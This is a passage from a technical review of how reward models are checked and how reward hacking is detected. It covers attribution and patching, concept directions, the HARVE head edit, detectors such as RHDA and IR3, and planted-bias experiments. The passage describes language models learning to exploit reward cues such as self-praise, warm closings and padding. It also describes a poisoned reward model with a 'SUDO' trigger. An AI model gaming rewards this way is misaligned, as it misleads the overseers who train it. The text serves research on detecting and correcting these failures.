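next token = the candidate v with the lowest r(prompt, text so far + v),

with an extra term to keep the text fluent. Because the candidates come from a well-behaved language model, the finished response should still be good, even though the search has pushed its score down. It counts as a failure if it scores below the rejected response from the original pair. To find bad responses with high scores, they train a second language model on preference pairs with the labels swapped and choose the token with the highest score instead.

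Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models they had trained on two public datasets about helpfulness and safety. REFORM found many good responses with low scores, but random edits and asking a language model to vary named attributes of a response did not. They then added corrected failures for 5% of the training pairs and retrained. The retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average than the originals when another language model made test responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, though they did slightly worse with capitalised words. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

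For a study of reward hacking, bad responses with high scores matter more, because training pushes a language model towards them. REFORM had no clear advantage at finding these, and the simpler methods found them too. Its output also depends on an outside judge, Google's Gemini, which Pathmanathan and Huang used to check that a supposedly good response was still good. If Gemini is wrong, the "failure" may be a correct score. REFORM also doesn't explain the examples it finds, so someone still has to work out which cue the failures share and then write bias probes to test it.

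## Whether the internal tools can be trusted after a pass

The internal tools in reward-lens are another way to look for the cue behind an error. They trace a score to parts of the network or to concepts such as confidence. Both models had passed the accuracy check, so Nadaf's results with these tools show how far each tool can be trusted after a pass.

### Splitting the score between components

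Attribution assigns each component a contribution of w_r·c_i, where c_i is the vector that component i adds to the hidden state. Suppose w_r is (2, 1), an attention block adds (1, 0) and an MLP adds (1, 3). The attention block contributes 2 points, the MLP contributes 5, and the score is 7 plus the constant. This works for any model with a linear reward head, even one with random weights, so the validity of the split doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

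Llama models divide the final hidden state by s, the typical size of its entries, before the reward head, so a component's real share is w_r·c_i/s. Nadaf treats this normalisation as part of w_r, but w_r is fixed and s differs between responses. Suppose a component adds 10 points before the division to both responses in a pair, and s is 2 for the better response and 2.5 for the worse. Its shares are then 5 and 4, so it is credited with one point of the margin even though it added the same amount to both.

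In Nadaf's results, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models and all three topics in that comparison. On Skywork, the lists of top ten components for any two topics overlapped by 82% to 100%, measured as shared components divided by all components on either list. Attribution therefore identifies almost the same components for a safety pair as for a verbosity pair. It can't show which cue a model rewards, because the last MLP could be responding to correctness or to length.

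The Reward Lens shows the same contributions as a running total. On Skywork, the margin reaches half its final value about 90% of the way through the network. This is expected if the last three MLPs contribute most of the margin, so the two results are nearly the same finding.

### Attribution compared with patching

Nadaf tested whether the components with large attributions also have large effects when their activity changes. For the first pair in each of three categories, Nadaf used the library to patch all 64 components one at a time, replacing a component's activity on the better response with its activity on the worse one. Nadaf then ranked the components twice, by the size of their attribution and of their patching effect. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings would be 1 if they matched, about 0 if they were unrelated and −1 if one reversed the other.

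| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.60 points, but the first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31. On the correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest patching effects. The model had passed the accuracy check, yet a user who read the attributions as causes would have picked the wrong components on both pairs.

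Nadaf's explanation is that redundant parallel paths compensate when patching disrupts a late MLP, but nothing downstream can make up for damage to an early layer. The part about early layers is convincing, because changing the first MLP's output changes the input to everything after it, whereas attribution counts only what that MLP adds directly along w_r.

Compensation can't explain the result for the last MLP, though, because only the normalisation and the reward head come after it. If patching replaced its activity at the final token of the better response with its activity at the final token of the worse one, the score would change by exactly the MLP's share of the margin, apart from the effect of normalisation. Attribution and patching would then agree. Yet Nadaf reports patching effects near zero for the late MLPs.

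A more likely cause is how the library aligns the two texts. It copies activity position by position from the start and stops at the end of the shorter text, but the score depends on the hidden state at the final token. If the better response ends at position 200 and the worse one at position 150, the library never patches position 200, so patching the last MLP can't change the score. If the better response is the shorter one, its final token receives activity from the middle of the other response. In both cases, patching and attribution measure different things.

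Users can check the patching code by patching the last MLP at the final tokens only. The effect should match the MLP's attribution after accounting for normalisation. This would be a much better positive control than the model's accuracy. Until somebody runs it, the negative correlations are weak evidence about how reward models work.

The small number of pairs is another reason for caution, as Nadaf acknowledges. The p-value of 0.0002 for the Skywork helpfulness pair treats the 64 components as the sample, so it doesn't measure how much the correlation varies between pairs. The six values in the table range from −0.445 to +0.125. Computing time is probably why there are so few pairs, since attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair and patching every component takes about 30 minutes. Thirty pairs in each of the three categories would take 45 hours per model, which is reasonable for a result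 this central to the paper.

A rank correlation over all 64 components may also be the wrong measure. It gives more weight to the order of 50 unimportant components than to which few are important. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which depends heavily on extreme values, was +0.42, while the rank correlation was +0.125. Counting how many of the top five components the two methods share would be more informative for finding the most important ones.

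### Patching has faults of its own

Attribution patching, the approximation that Zhang and Wang test against exact patching, is a different method from attribution. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a component's activity. The gradient includes the effects of later layers, but the method assumes those layers respond in proportion to the change in the component's activity.

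On Llama 3.1 8B, the model family that Skywork is built on, this assumption often failed. For the five components with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang found an average error of about 20% of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53% on a test of factual recall. A correction that divides the change into five steps reduced the first two errors to 3.5% and 6.5%, but the factual recall error only to 49%. They traced most of the error to how later layers respond to a change. Attribution ignores that response, so there is little reason to expect it to predict patching effects for early components.

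The approximation's accuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with exact patching on two models that control robots. On one, the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.972. On the other, the approximation found that changing direction words had the largest positive effect of any kind of change, but exact patching found that the effect was negative. Close agreement on one reward model therefore doesn't guarantee close agreement on another.

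Exact patching has a different weakness. It can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. After a swap in the first MLP, the hidden state at a given position combines one word's embedding with the MLP's output for a different word. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the swap had an effect of 30.31 points, nearly five times the model's average margin on such pairs. An effect that large suggests that the swap garbled the input, not that the first MLP contains the model's preference.

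The library includes a check for such states. It fits a normal distribution to a component's activity on ordinary text and, by default, flags any patched activity more than 2 units from the centre. The units are Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread in every direction. But the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so an ordinary point lies about √4096 = 64 units from the centre. Unless the code rescales the distance, the default threshold would flag everything. A user should first run the check on unpatched responses, since it should pass nearly all of them.

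### Why the concept lines are straight

The library scales each concept direction v to length 1. Nadaf added multiples of it, from −2 to 2, to the hidden state and measured the change in score. By default, this happens at the final layer, where the algebra fixes the result:

w_r·(h + αv) − w_r·h = α(w_r·v).

The change in score is proportional to α, so the points must lie on a straight line, and its slope is w_r·v. The alignment that Nadaf reports is the cosine of the angle between v and w_r, which equals w_r·v divided by the length of w_r. The slope divided by the alignment should therefore be the same number for every concept, and on Skywork it very nearly is:

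| Concept | Alignment | Slope | Slope ÷ alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 |

Normalisation and 16-bit rounding could account for the small differences in the last column. Normalisation would hardly bend the lines, because it only matters if the added vector noticeably changes the length of the hidden state. If that length were 100, adding a vector of length 2 would change it by at most 2%.

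A random direction would also give a straight line, so the straight line for agreement is not strong evidence that the model represents the concept as a linear direction, although Nadaf treats it as such. The slopes are causal only in the sense that adding the vector changes the score, and they add almost no information to the alignments. Adding the direction at an earlier layer, which the library allows, would be a real test because later layers could then amplify it, leave it unused or convert it into something else.

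On ArmoRM, the alignment matches the sign of the slope for all six concepts, but the ratio of slope to alignment varies by a factor of about two, from 0.046 to 0.102. The comparison is a rough test of the alignment because the alignment uses the library's average of the rating vectors, whereas the score depends on the gate and the verbosity correction that Wang and colleagues built in. Nadaf also notes that ArmoRM's slopes are about 1% of Skywork's. Most of that difference comes from the scoring scale, since ArmoRM's margins are also about 1% of Skywork's.

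### Conflicts between the concept directions and the bias probes

Skywork's slopes are positive for both confidence and hedging, although these are opposites. Its positive slopes for confidence, verbosity and agreement also conflict with the bias probes, which suggested that Skywork penalises confidence, length and sycophancy.

These results look like a disagreement between the model's internal workings and its behaviour, but the algebra gives a simpler account. The direction v is the average difference in hidden states divided by its length, L. Normalisation aside, multiplying by w_r turns hidden states into scores, so

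w_r·v = (average score with the property − average score without it) / L.

A slope at the final layer is therefore positive whenever the examples with the property score higher on average. The bias probes also measure an average difference in score, between versions with and without a cue. Both tools measure essentially the same thing on different pairs, so the conflicts must come from the pairs.

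The positive slopes for both confidence and hedging suggest that the examples differ in more than the named property. If both the confident and the hedged examples were longer or better written than their counterparts, Skywork could score them higher for that reason. Even a small shared difference could be enough. Given their alignments with w_r, the two directions could be nearly opposite, with a cosine as low as −0.87, and still both raise the score. Anyone with the library can score the concept examples and read them to look for the common factor.

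The probes are no more reliable, because the effects can't be told apart from chance. Larger tests give the concept directions some support. Fein and colleagues found that later Skywork models prefer direct answers to hedged ones. On RM-Bench, this version of Skywork does better when the correct response is longer and more heavily formatted. But the same method also gives hedging a positive slope, so it may have the right sign for confidence by accident.

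Nadaf discusses one of the three conflicts and regards its two results as consistent, because Skywork could reward substantive agreement, meaning correctness, and penalise flattering agreement. This is plausible, because the biased version in each sycophancy probe agrees with a false claim. But it does not explain the conflicts over confidence and length, whereas uncontrolled differences between the pairs could explain all three. Testing Nadaf's explanation would require examples that agree with true claims and with false ones, each with and without flattery.

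Nadaf suggests editing the reward head to suppress concepts that are open to hacking, and names agreement on Skywork as a candidate. If the agreement direction partly represents correctness, removing it would make the reward model worse at recognising correct answers. High accuracy on the diagnostic set would not reveal this problem, because it doesn't measure whether the concept examples differ only in the concept.

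### Labels on ArmoRM's ratings

ArmoRM appears to avoid the problem of finding concepts, since each of its 19 ratings has a name, such as helpfulness or honesty. Wang and colleagues hoped users could inspect these parts. If a score came 60% from length and 40% from helpfulness, for instance, a developer could see the verbosity bias and correct it.

ArmoRM's 94.2% accuracy is for the combined score and does not validate the separate ratings. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on preference pairs while keeping the ratings fixed, so the gate could learn to give a poor rating little weight. If the honesty rating actually measured fluency, the combined score could still rank nearly every easy pair correctly, but the honesty rating would mislead a user who read it.

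Testing each rating separately on the same pairs would give only limited evidence that its label is right, because the better response in an easy pair is often more honest, more helpful and clearer at once. A fluency rating labelled "honesty" could therefore rank most pairs correctly. The test needs pairs in which people judged one response more honest and the two about equal in everything else. It should also check how well the other 18 ratings predict those judgements. If the helpfulness rating predicts honesty judgements as well as the honesty rating does, the labels don't distinguish the two. A low score on ordinary preference data would be just as ambiguous, because people may have chosen a response for reasons unrelated to the label.

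### Building directions from fooled pairs

HARVE, the editing method from the group behind RewardHackBench, does carry out the kind of edit that Nadaf proposes. Liu and colleagues start with the three or four kinds of legal hack on which a reward model does worst in the training data. For each kind, they keep only the fooled pairs. They average the difference in hidden states, hacked minus correct, to get a direction v, and subtract that direction from the reward head. With a single direction, the edit is

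w_new = w_r − α(w_r·v)v.

At α = 1, the new reward head gives no weight to movement along v. With several directions, the method removes the whole space they span. It changes nothing else in the network and involves no retraining.

For Skywork, the four worst kinds were legalese padding, citation inflation, missing elements and hedge stripping. The training data had 79 such pairs, and 30 of them fooled the model. The directions Liu and colleagues built from all the pairs had an average alignment with w_r of −0.09, compared with +0.29 for directions built from the fooled pairs alone. Across the eight reward models, using only the fooled pairs raised the average from −0.05 to +0.24. Liu and colleagues infer that the fooled pairs better isolate what a reward model wrongly rewards.

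The change of sign can't support that inference, because selecting only fooled pairs guarantees it. In each fooled pair the hacked response scores higher, so w_r·(h_hacked − h_correct) is positive, and so is its average, whatever the pairs contain. A model called GRM was fooled by all 20 hedge-stripping pairs, so the selection removed nothing, and its two alignments were 0.334 and 0.333.

The size of the alignment is not guaranteed and is more informative. If the differences in hidden states pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, selecting seven or eight fooled pairs would give an alignment of only about 0.03. Real differences are not random, so a fair baseline would be higher, but nobody has measured it.

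The selection does matter for the edit. Write Δ for the difference in hidden states between a hacked response and its correct counterpart. The edit changes the hacked response's advantage from w_r·Δ to

w_r·Δ − α(w_r·v)(v·Δ).

If w_r·v is positive, the edit lowers the scores of hacked responses that lie along v relative to the correct ones. If it is negative, as it usually was for Skywork when the direction came from all the pairs, the edit raises their relative scores and makes the problem worse.

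The best evidence for HARVE is its performance on pairs that it did not use to find the directions. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on the targeted kinds of hack rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points across the eight models, but their results table gives an average of 24.0. In the table, Skywork's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 84.4% on the targeted kinds and fell from 91.2% to 89.6% on the others. They also write that all eight models improved on the other kinds, but the table shows small losses for three of them.

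Skywork also improved on RM-Bench's hard pairs, from 54.7% to 61.2%, averaged over five subject groups. The groups that improved included chat, programming and mathematics, so the directions capture more than legal phrasing. This test is slightly less independent, because Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing α.

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out what the directions represent. They computed a style direction by comparing long correct responses with short ones, and its average cosine with Skywork's hacking directions was 0.52. Removing the style direction alone raised Skywork's accuracy on the targeted hacks by 1.4 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 1.8, and removing the full directions raised it by 12.2. They conclude that reward hacking comes from interacting directions. But the reward head is linear, so the interaction may come from the edit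 itself. The edit formula multiplies v by itself, so subtracting a whole vector from w_r is not the same as subtracting its parts separately. Still, the result shows that general style explains only a small part of the gain.

HARVE uses an internal measurement to predict that a particular change will correct particular errors, and results on new pairs confirm the prediction. Attribution and the concept slopes have not been tested this way. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether a language model trained on HARVE's edited scores would hack them less.

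Their method also shows why a set that a model almost always gets right is poor material for studying hacking. If Skywork ranked 138 diagnostic pairs with 93.5% accuracy, only nine were fooled pairs, or one or two for each of the six topics. Collecting 30 fooled pairs at that error rate would require about 460 diagnostic pairs, compared with about 45 of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, which Skywork gets wrong about two times in three.

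### Pairs that flip after rewording

Some failures are hidden among the pairs that a model ranks correctly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) takes only such pairs and tries to reverse the ranking without changing which response is better. One method finds the five words or word fragments in each response that most affect the scores, has GPT-4o reword the text there, and repeats this until the ranking flips, up to 15 times. Another appends a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one.

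Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model than the one Nadaf tested, correctly ranked 61.9% of 2,312 pairs about harmlessness. Rewording reversed 41.0% of those correct rankings, and the added phrases reversed 36.0%. A correct ranking is therefore weaker evidence about a pair than it appears, since the model might have misranked an equivalent pair.

These are worst-case figures, because the search stops as soon as it succeeds. Ordinary paraphrasing had little effect on accuracy in *Personalized RewardBench*. Some rewordings also change more than the wording. In one printed example, "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" becomes "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". A person might reasonably like the second version less, in which case the change in the model's ranking would not be an error.

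The same study includes a reward model that other researchers had poisoned. Putting the word "SUDO" at the end of the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings on the harmlessness pairs. Without that word, its accuracy on the same pairs was 73.9%, the highest of the four reward models in the study. It was also the most accurate on a set of pairs about truthfulness, so choosing a model by accuracy on either set would have selected the poisoned one.

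To detect the altered pairs, the study uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on hidden states from a middle layer. A small classifier compares the features of the two responses and predicts whether a pair is original or altered. For reworded pairs on the newer Skywork model, the classifier was 94.6% accurate with these features but only 50.9% accurate, close to guessing, with the raw hidden states.

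The classifier's accuracy seems to depend partly on which model did the rewording. It fell to 72.5% when Claude replaced GPT-4o. The classifier may have learned GPT-4o's style as well as signs of an unstable preference. A useful control would be to test it on GPT-4o rewordings that did not flip the ranking. If it flagged those as often as the ones that did, it would be detecting GPT-4o's style rather than instability.

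Features that help detect an altered pair may not be the ones that cause the model to reverse its ranking. When the researchers suppressed the 200 features that the alterations increased most, the newer Skywork model recovered the correct ranking in only 29.5% of the reworded pairs. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs that it had ranked correctly also fell, from 100% to 85.8%. A learned correction to the score, based on all the features, worked much better on pairs with added phrases, restoring the correct ranking in 81.3% of them, but in only 20.5% of the reworded pairs.

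This affects the sparse-autoencoder analysis Nadaf has planned, which would rank features by their projection onto w_r. At the final layer, the projection gives a feature's direct contribution to the score. At a middle layer, it ignores what the later layers do with the feature, which is also what attribution misses and patching captures. A user would still have to change the feature and check whether the scores of new pairs change as predicted.

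## Testing a detector against known hacks and actual training

A researcher can confirm a single claim about one reward model by changing a feature and seeing whether the scores change. To measure a detector's error rates, the researcher has to run it on several reward models, some with deliberately planted biases, without knowing which ones have them. Even a detector that does well may report biases that make no difference in practice, so it is also worth training a language model against the reward model to see which biases the language model exploits.

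### Forty reward models with known answers

Suppose a team wants to know whether a detector can find a preference for long responses. They train 40 reward models on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. For 20 of the models, they first relabel some pairs so that the longer response counts as better. A colleague hides which models were trained on the relabeled pairs, and the team fixes the detector's threshold before running it.

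Suppose the planted preference has a true effect of d = 1, and the detector reports a bias whenever a t-test gives p < 0.05. With two length probes, the test detects a bias of this size about 9% of the time, so the detector would find about two of the 20 biased models. With 30 probes, it would find practically all of them. Either way, it would wrongly report about one clean model, because the threshold allows a 5% false positive rate.

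That calculation assumes the probes are sound. If the long versions also contain more repetition, a clean model that penalizes repetition will look biased against length, and adding more probes of the same kind will make this false alarm more likely. Nobody would notice the error unless the test included clean models.

Forty models still give only rough estimates. If the detector flags 18 of the 20 biased models and 5 of the 20 clean ones, as in the earlier example, the 95% intervals are 70% to 97% for sensitivity and 11% to 47% for the false alarm rate. The likelihood ratio is 3.6, with an interval of about 1.7 to 7.8. Forty models are therefore enough to tell a useful detector from a useless one, but not to rank two decent ones.

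The "clean" models may also have a length bias of their own, since ordinary preference data tends to favour longer responses. The detector would then get a false alarm for being right. One remedy is to plant a cue that ordinary data could not have taught, such as an invented closing phrase. Another is to add a bonus to the score of a finished model:

r_new = r + β·c(response),

where c is 1 if the response contains the cue and 0 otherwise. This takes no training, and the team knows the exact size of the bias. But the bonus sits outside the network, so attribution and concept directions can't find it. Testing those tools requires a bias in the weights, like the one in the poisoned reward model that reverses its rankings when a prompt ends in "SUDO".

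The same experiment can test the accuracy check itself. The team would include some reward models that fail the check and compare the detector's error rate on those with its rate on the models that pass. If the two rates are about the same, the check doesn't help decide when to trust the detector.

### Planted biases in rubric-based training

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added this kind of bonus to a different type of reward. In rubric-based training, a general-purpose language model scores each response against written criteria, and the score serves as the reward. The team used that score as the "clean" reward and added 0.5 whenever a second judge found a planted feature. The four features were particular words, warm closing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed output structure.

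Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained with each bonus on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight runs, it learned to exploit the bonus, so the combined reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell.

The researchers estimated when hacking began by tracking the gap between the two rewards and the share of top-scoring responses with the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step as the reference. The "known" onset is therefore calculated, and in one run different thresholds gave starting steps from 301 to 443.

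The paper's own detector, RHDA, is a language model with tools for sampling training records and running code on them. It had access to the prompts, responses, criteria and combined scores at each step, but not the clean reward or the bonus. The table gives the results for its best version.

| Task and planted feature | Reference onset (range) | RHDA's answer | Shortcut that RHDA named |
|---|---|---|---|
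| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | commentary on the answer |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | wordiness and repeated "empower" |
| Instructions, structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | format template |
| Medical, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | longer answers |
| Medical, warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | padding with commentary |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | self-praise |

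RHDA's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the run with the vague onset. The same language model in a general coding tool, without RHDA's method, was off by 198 steps in total. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 steps and evaluated each step separately, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Giving it the scores as well didn't help. A habit such as ending every answer with "feel free to ask" looks harmless in one response and stands out only when someone compares early responses with late ones.

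Wang and colleagues left the two runs without hacking out of the detector test, so the results give no false-alarm rate. A program that always reported hacking would have had perfect sensitivity. They also scored only the timing of the hacking, not whether the detector named the right shortcut. In the medical run with planted words, RHDA's timing was off by five steps, but it named length as the shortcut even though it cited "feel free" as evidence. A developer who acted on that label might have added a length penalty and left the real bias in place. The purpose of a cue detector is to name the right cue, so a validation study has to score that.

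### Detectors that flag outputs

RHDA reads training records. Two other studies tested detectors that classify individual outputs as hacked or clean, and both included clean cases.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what a language model had learned to value. They collected responses from the model before and after RLHF, then trained a new reward network to recognise the later responses. Anything that became much more common during training gets a high reconstructed reward. They used a sparse autoencoder to split this reward into features, and a small set of labelled hacked responses to find which features contribute unusually strongly to the reward for hacking. The hacking score is the combined contribution of those features.

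They reported results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response gets a higher hacking score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Kind of hacking | IR3 | Reward score alone | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Overlong answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Needless refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

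IR3 did best in all three cases, but it was trained on labelled examples of each kind of hack, whereas a threshold on the reward score uses none. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples. Beigi and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the test responses, which matters because a detector can score well by matching the labeller's habits. Because IR3 requires examples of a hack to detect it, it can't be expected to find one that nobody has thought of.

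The researchers could check each reconstructed reward against the original because they knew which reward model they had trained against. ArmoRM was the hardest of the five to recover. Its reconstruction ranked 83.8% of pairs the same way as the original, compared with 85.5% to 87.8% for the others. An auditor who used it to look for ArmoRM's biases would be relying on a copy that disagrees with the original on about one pair in six.

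RH-Detect reports error rates at a fixed threshold, which users need more than an AUROC. Quan and colleagues found false-alarm rates from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. On 10,000 clean outputs, those rates would produce 220 and 3,530 false alarms. For the four strongest models with complete results, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on long records of tool use than on other material. Accuracy fell only about half as much because the models still classified most clean records correctly.

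They also measured how much testing on familiar datasets overstates a detector's performance. After they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on labelled examples from six datasets, its AUROC on new examples from the same six rose from 0.783 to 0.997. When they trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, the average rose only from 0.859 to 0.895, and on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A team that plants biases should therefore hold out whole kinds of bias and whole sources of text for testing, as well as individual examples.

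A detector should also have to outperform the simplest check that could do the same job. If a program can compute the right answer to a task, comparing answers will find every wrong answer that was rewarded, and a classifier trained on hidden states can improve on that only by giving an earlier warning. In the IR3 results, a simple rule scored 0.79 on overlong answers but only 0.63 on needless refusals, so a more complex detector is easier to justify for refusals.

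None of these three studies tests a detector like the one in reward-lens, which examines a reward model's scores before any training. They do show how to build such a test, but the test would have to account for a problem from the rubric experiments, where two planted biases worth half a point each went unexploited.

### Why some biases go unexploited

A bias in the reward can affect training only if the language model sometimes produces the cue. Best-of-N sampling is the simplest example. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

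Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, the cue adds one standard deviation to a response's score, and 10% of the language model's responses contain it. If the cue is unrelated to quality, the chosen response will contain it about 34% of the time when N is 16. If only one response in 1,000 contains the cue, the same bias raises its share of chosen responses to about 0.4%. The detector's d would be the same in both cases.

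Anyone with a flagged cue can run this test in an afternoon by counting how often the cue appears in random responses and in chosen ones. Some cues go along with quality, so the count needs a further comparison. For example, chosen responses may be longer because the better answers were longer. Subtracting the cue's estimated effect from the score and choosing again would show how much of the increase comes from the bias.

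Training can go further than best-of-N, since each update makes the rewarded behaviour more common and so easier to reward again. Wang and colleagues investigated what determines how soon hacking begins. They used an odds ratio to compare how often the planted feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses over the first 60 steps, with a ratio above 1 meaning it was more common in successful ones. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and hacking began after step 450. For the warm tone in medical answers, the ratio was 1.02 and hacking began at step 68. The rank correlation between the ratio and the step at which hacking began is −0.83, which just misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold because there were only six runs. It is plausible, though, that ordinary training spreads a habit that good answers already have.

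Hacking also began earlier with larger bonuses. With planted words in medical answers, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The fixed structure spread slowly at every bonus size, and Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger language model might exploit it sooner.

Hacks that the model found late in training could still be harmful. The self-praise hack was one of the last to appear, so a short training run would have missed it. Ordinary training raised the model's score on the medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

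### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The reward model's scores also affect how fast training moves, and accuracy is a poor predictor of that speed. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow.

Most RLHF uses policy gradient methods, which make a response more likely if it scores above the average for the language model's own responses and less likely if it scores below. The size of the change depends on how far the score is from the average. If all the responses get nearly the same score, training hardly changes the language model, even when the reward model ranks them correctly.

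Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two such responses:

Var(r) = ½·E[(r(y) − r(y′))²].

Suppose a language model gives two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and −1, for a variance of 1, and another scores them 0.01 and −0.01, for a variance of 0.0001. Both pairs count as correct. By the theorem, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as Var^(−1/3), so the minimum time is about 22 times as long with the second reward model.

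In that example, a developer could multiply the scores by 100. Rescaling would not help a reward model that uses most of its range to separate good answers from nonsense and almost none of it to separate two competent answers. Such a model does well on a diagnostic set of easy pairs, but a competent chatbot rarely writes nonsense, so its responses all get similar scores.

To test the theory, the researchers used ArmoRM's scores as the known true preference. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of pairs written by Pythia-2.8B, the language model they planned to train. They made a sixth reward by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. Then they put all the rewards on the same scale and trained Pythia with each one, and with ArmoRM itself.

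| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on Pythia's responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on none of Pythia's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

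The squeezed reward raised ArmoRM's score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score more than training on ArmoRM directly. Across the six rewards other than ArmoRM itself, the gain in ArmoRM's score after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

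Much of the negative correlation comes from the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, and they note that other collections of reward models may not show it. They also don't conclude that accuracy is unimportant. With longer training, the imperfect rewards stopped helping sooner, and ArmoRM's score could fall as Pythia began to hack them. High variance speeds up training toward whatever the reward model scores highly. In a second experiment with public reward models, a small one called RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in ArmoRM's.

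For someone validating a detector, the result is mainly a warning about negative findings. If a reward model gives the language model's responses nearly equal scores, a short training run may show no hacking because the language model has barely changed. The researcher should keep training until the reward has risen substantially, and report the reward variance and how far the reward rose.

Because this design uses ArmoRM as the truth, a language model that exploits one of ArmoRM's biases will appear to be improving. The design can reveal errors that a reward model makes relative to ArmoRM, but not errors that the two share. Skywork may share some of ArmoRM's errors because it learned most of its preferences from ArmoRM's labels.

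### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so accuracy should matter more there. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *RewardBench 2* with 113 reward models. They generated 16 responses per prompt with a version of the Tulu 3 8B language model, picked the response each reward model scored highest, and graded those picks on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The average result across the tests correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2.

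In actual training, by contrast, a higher benchmark score helped only up to a modest level. Seventeen reward models were used to train the same language model, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Weak reward models gave weak results, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 gave about equally good results, close to the 60.3 of a version trained directly on preference pairs.

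Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. Malik and colleagues traced this to reward models that came from a different starting model than the language model, or that had learned from different prompts than those used in the later training. Their examples were reward models based on Llama Instruct and reward models trained only on Skywork's data. The Skywork model that Nadaf tested fits both descriptions, so its 93.5% on a diagnostic set would be a poor reason to choose it for training Tulu.

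In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up to the work on reward variance, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. They measured the reward models' accuracy on examples from the training prompts, which should make accuracy a better predictor of the gain from training. The rank correlation between the two was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was "markedly less predictive" than accuracy on the training examples.

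Their explanation is that accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, although many have no effect on training. Suppose a language model's responses to a prompt score 2 on average, and the reward model gives 0.5 to the better response in a test pair and 1 to the worse. The ranking is wrong, but both scores are below average, so training discourages both responses.

Some reward model errors help training. If a language model often writes a mediocre response that deserves a score of 0.8 and rarely writes an excellent one that deserves 1, training can settle on the mediocre response for a very long time, because it is above average and much easier to find. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1 keeps training from stalling there. Shang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients, this error can save an arbitrarily large amount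 of training time.

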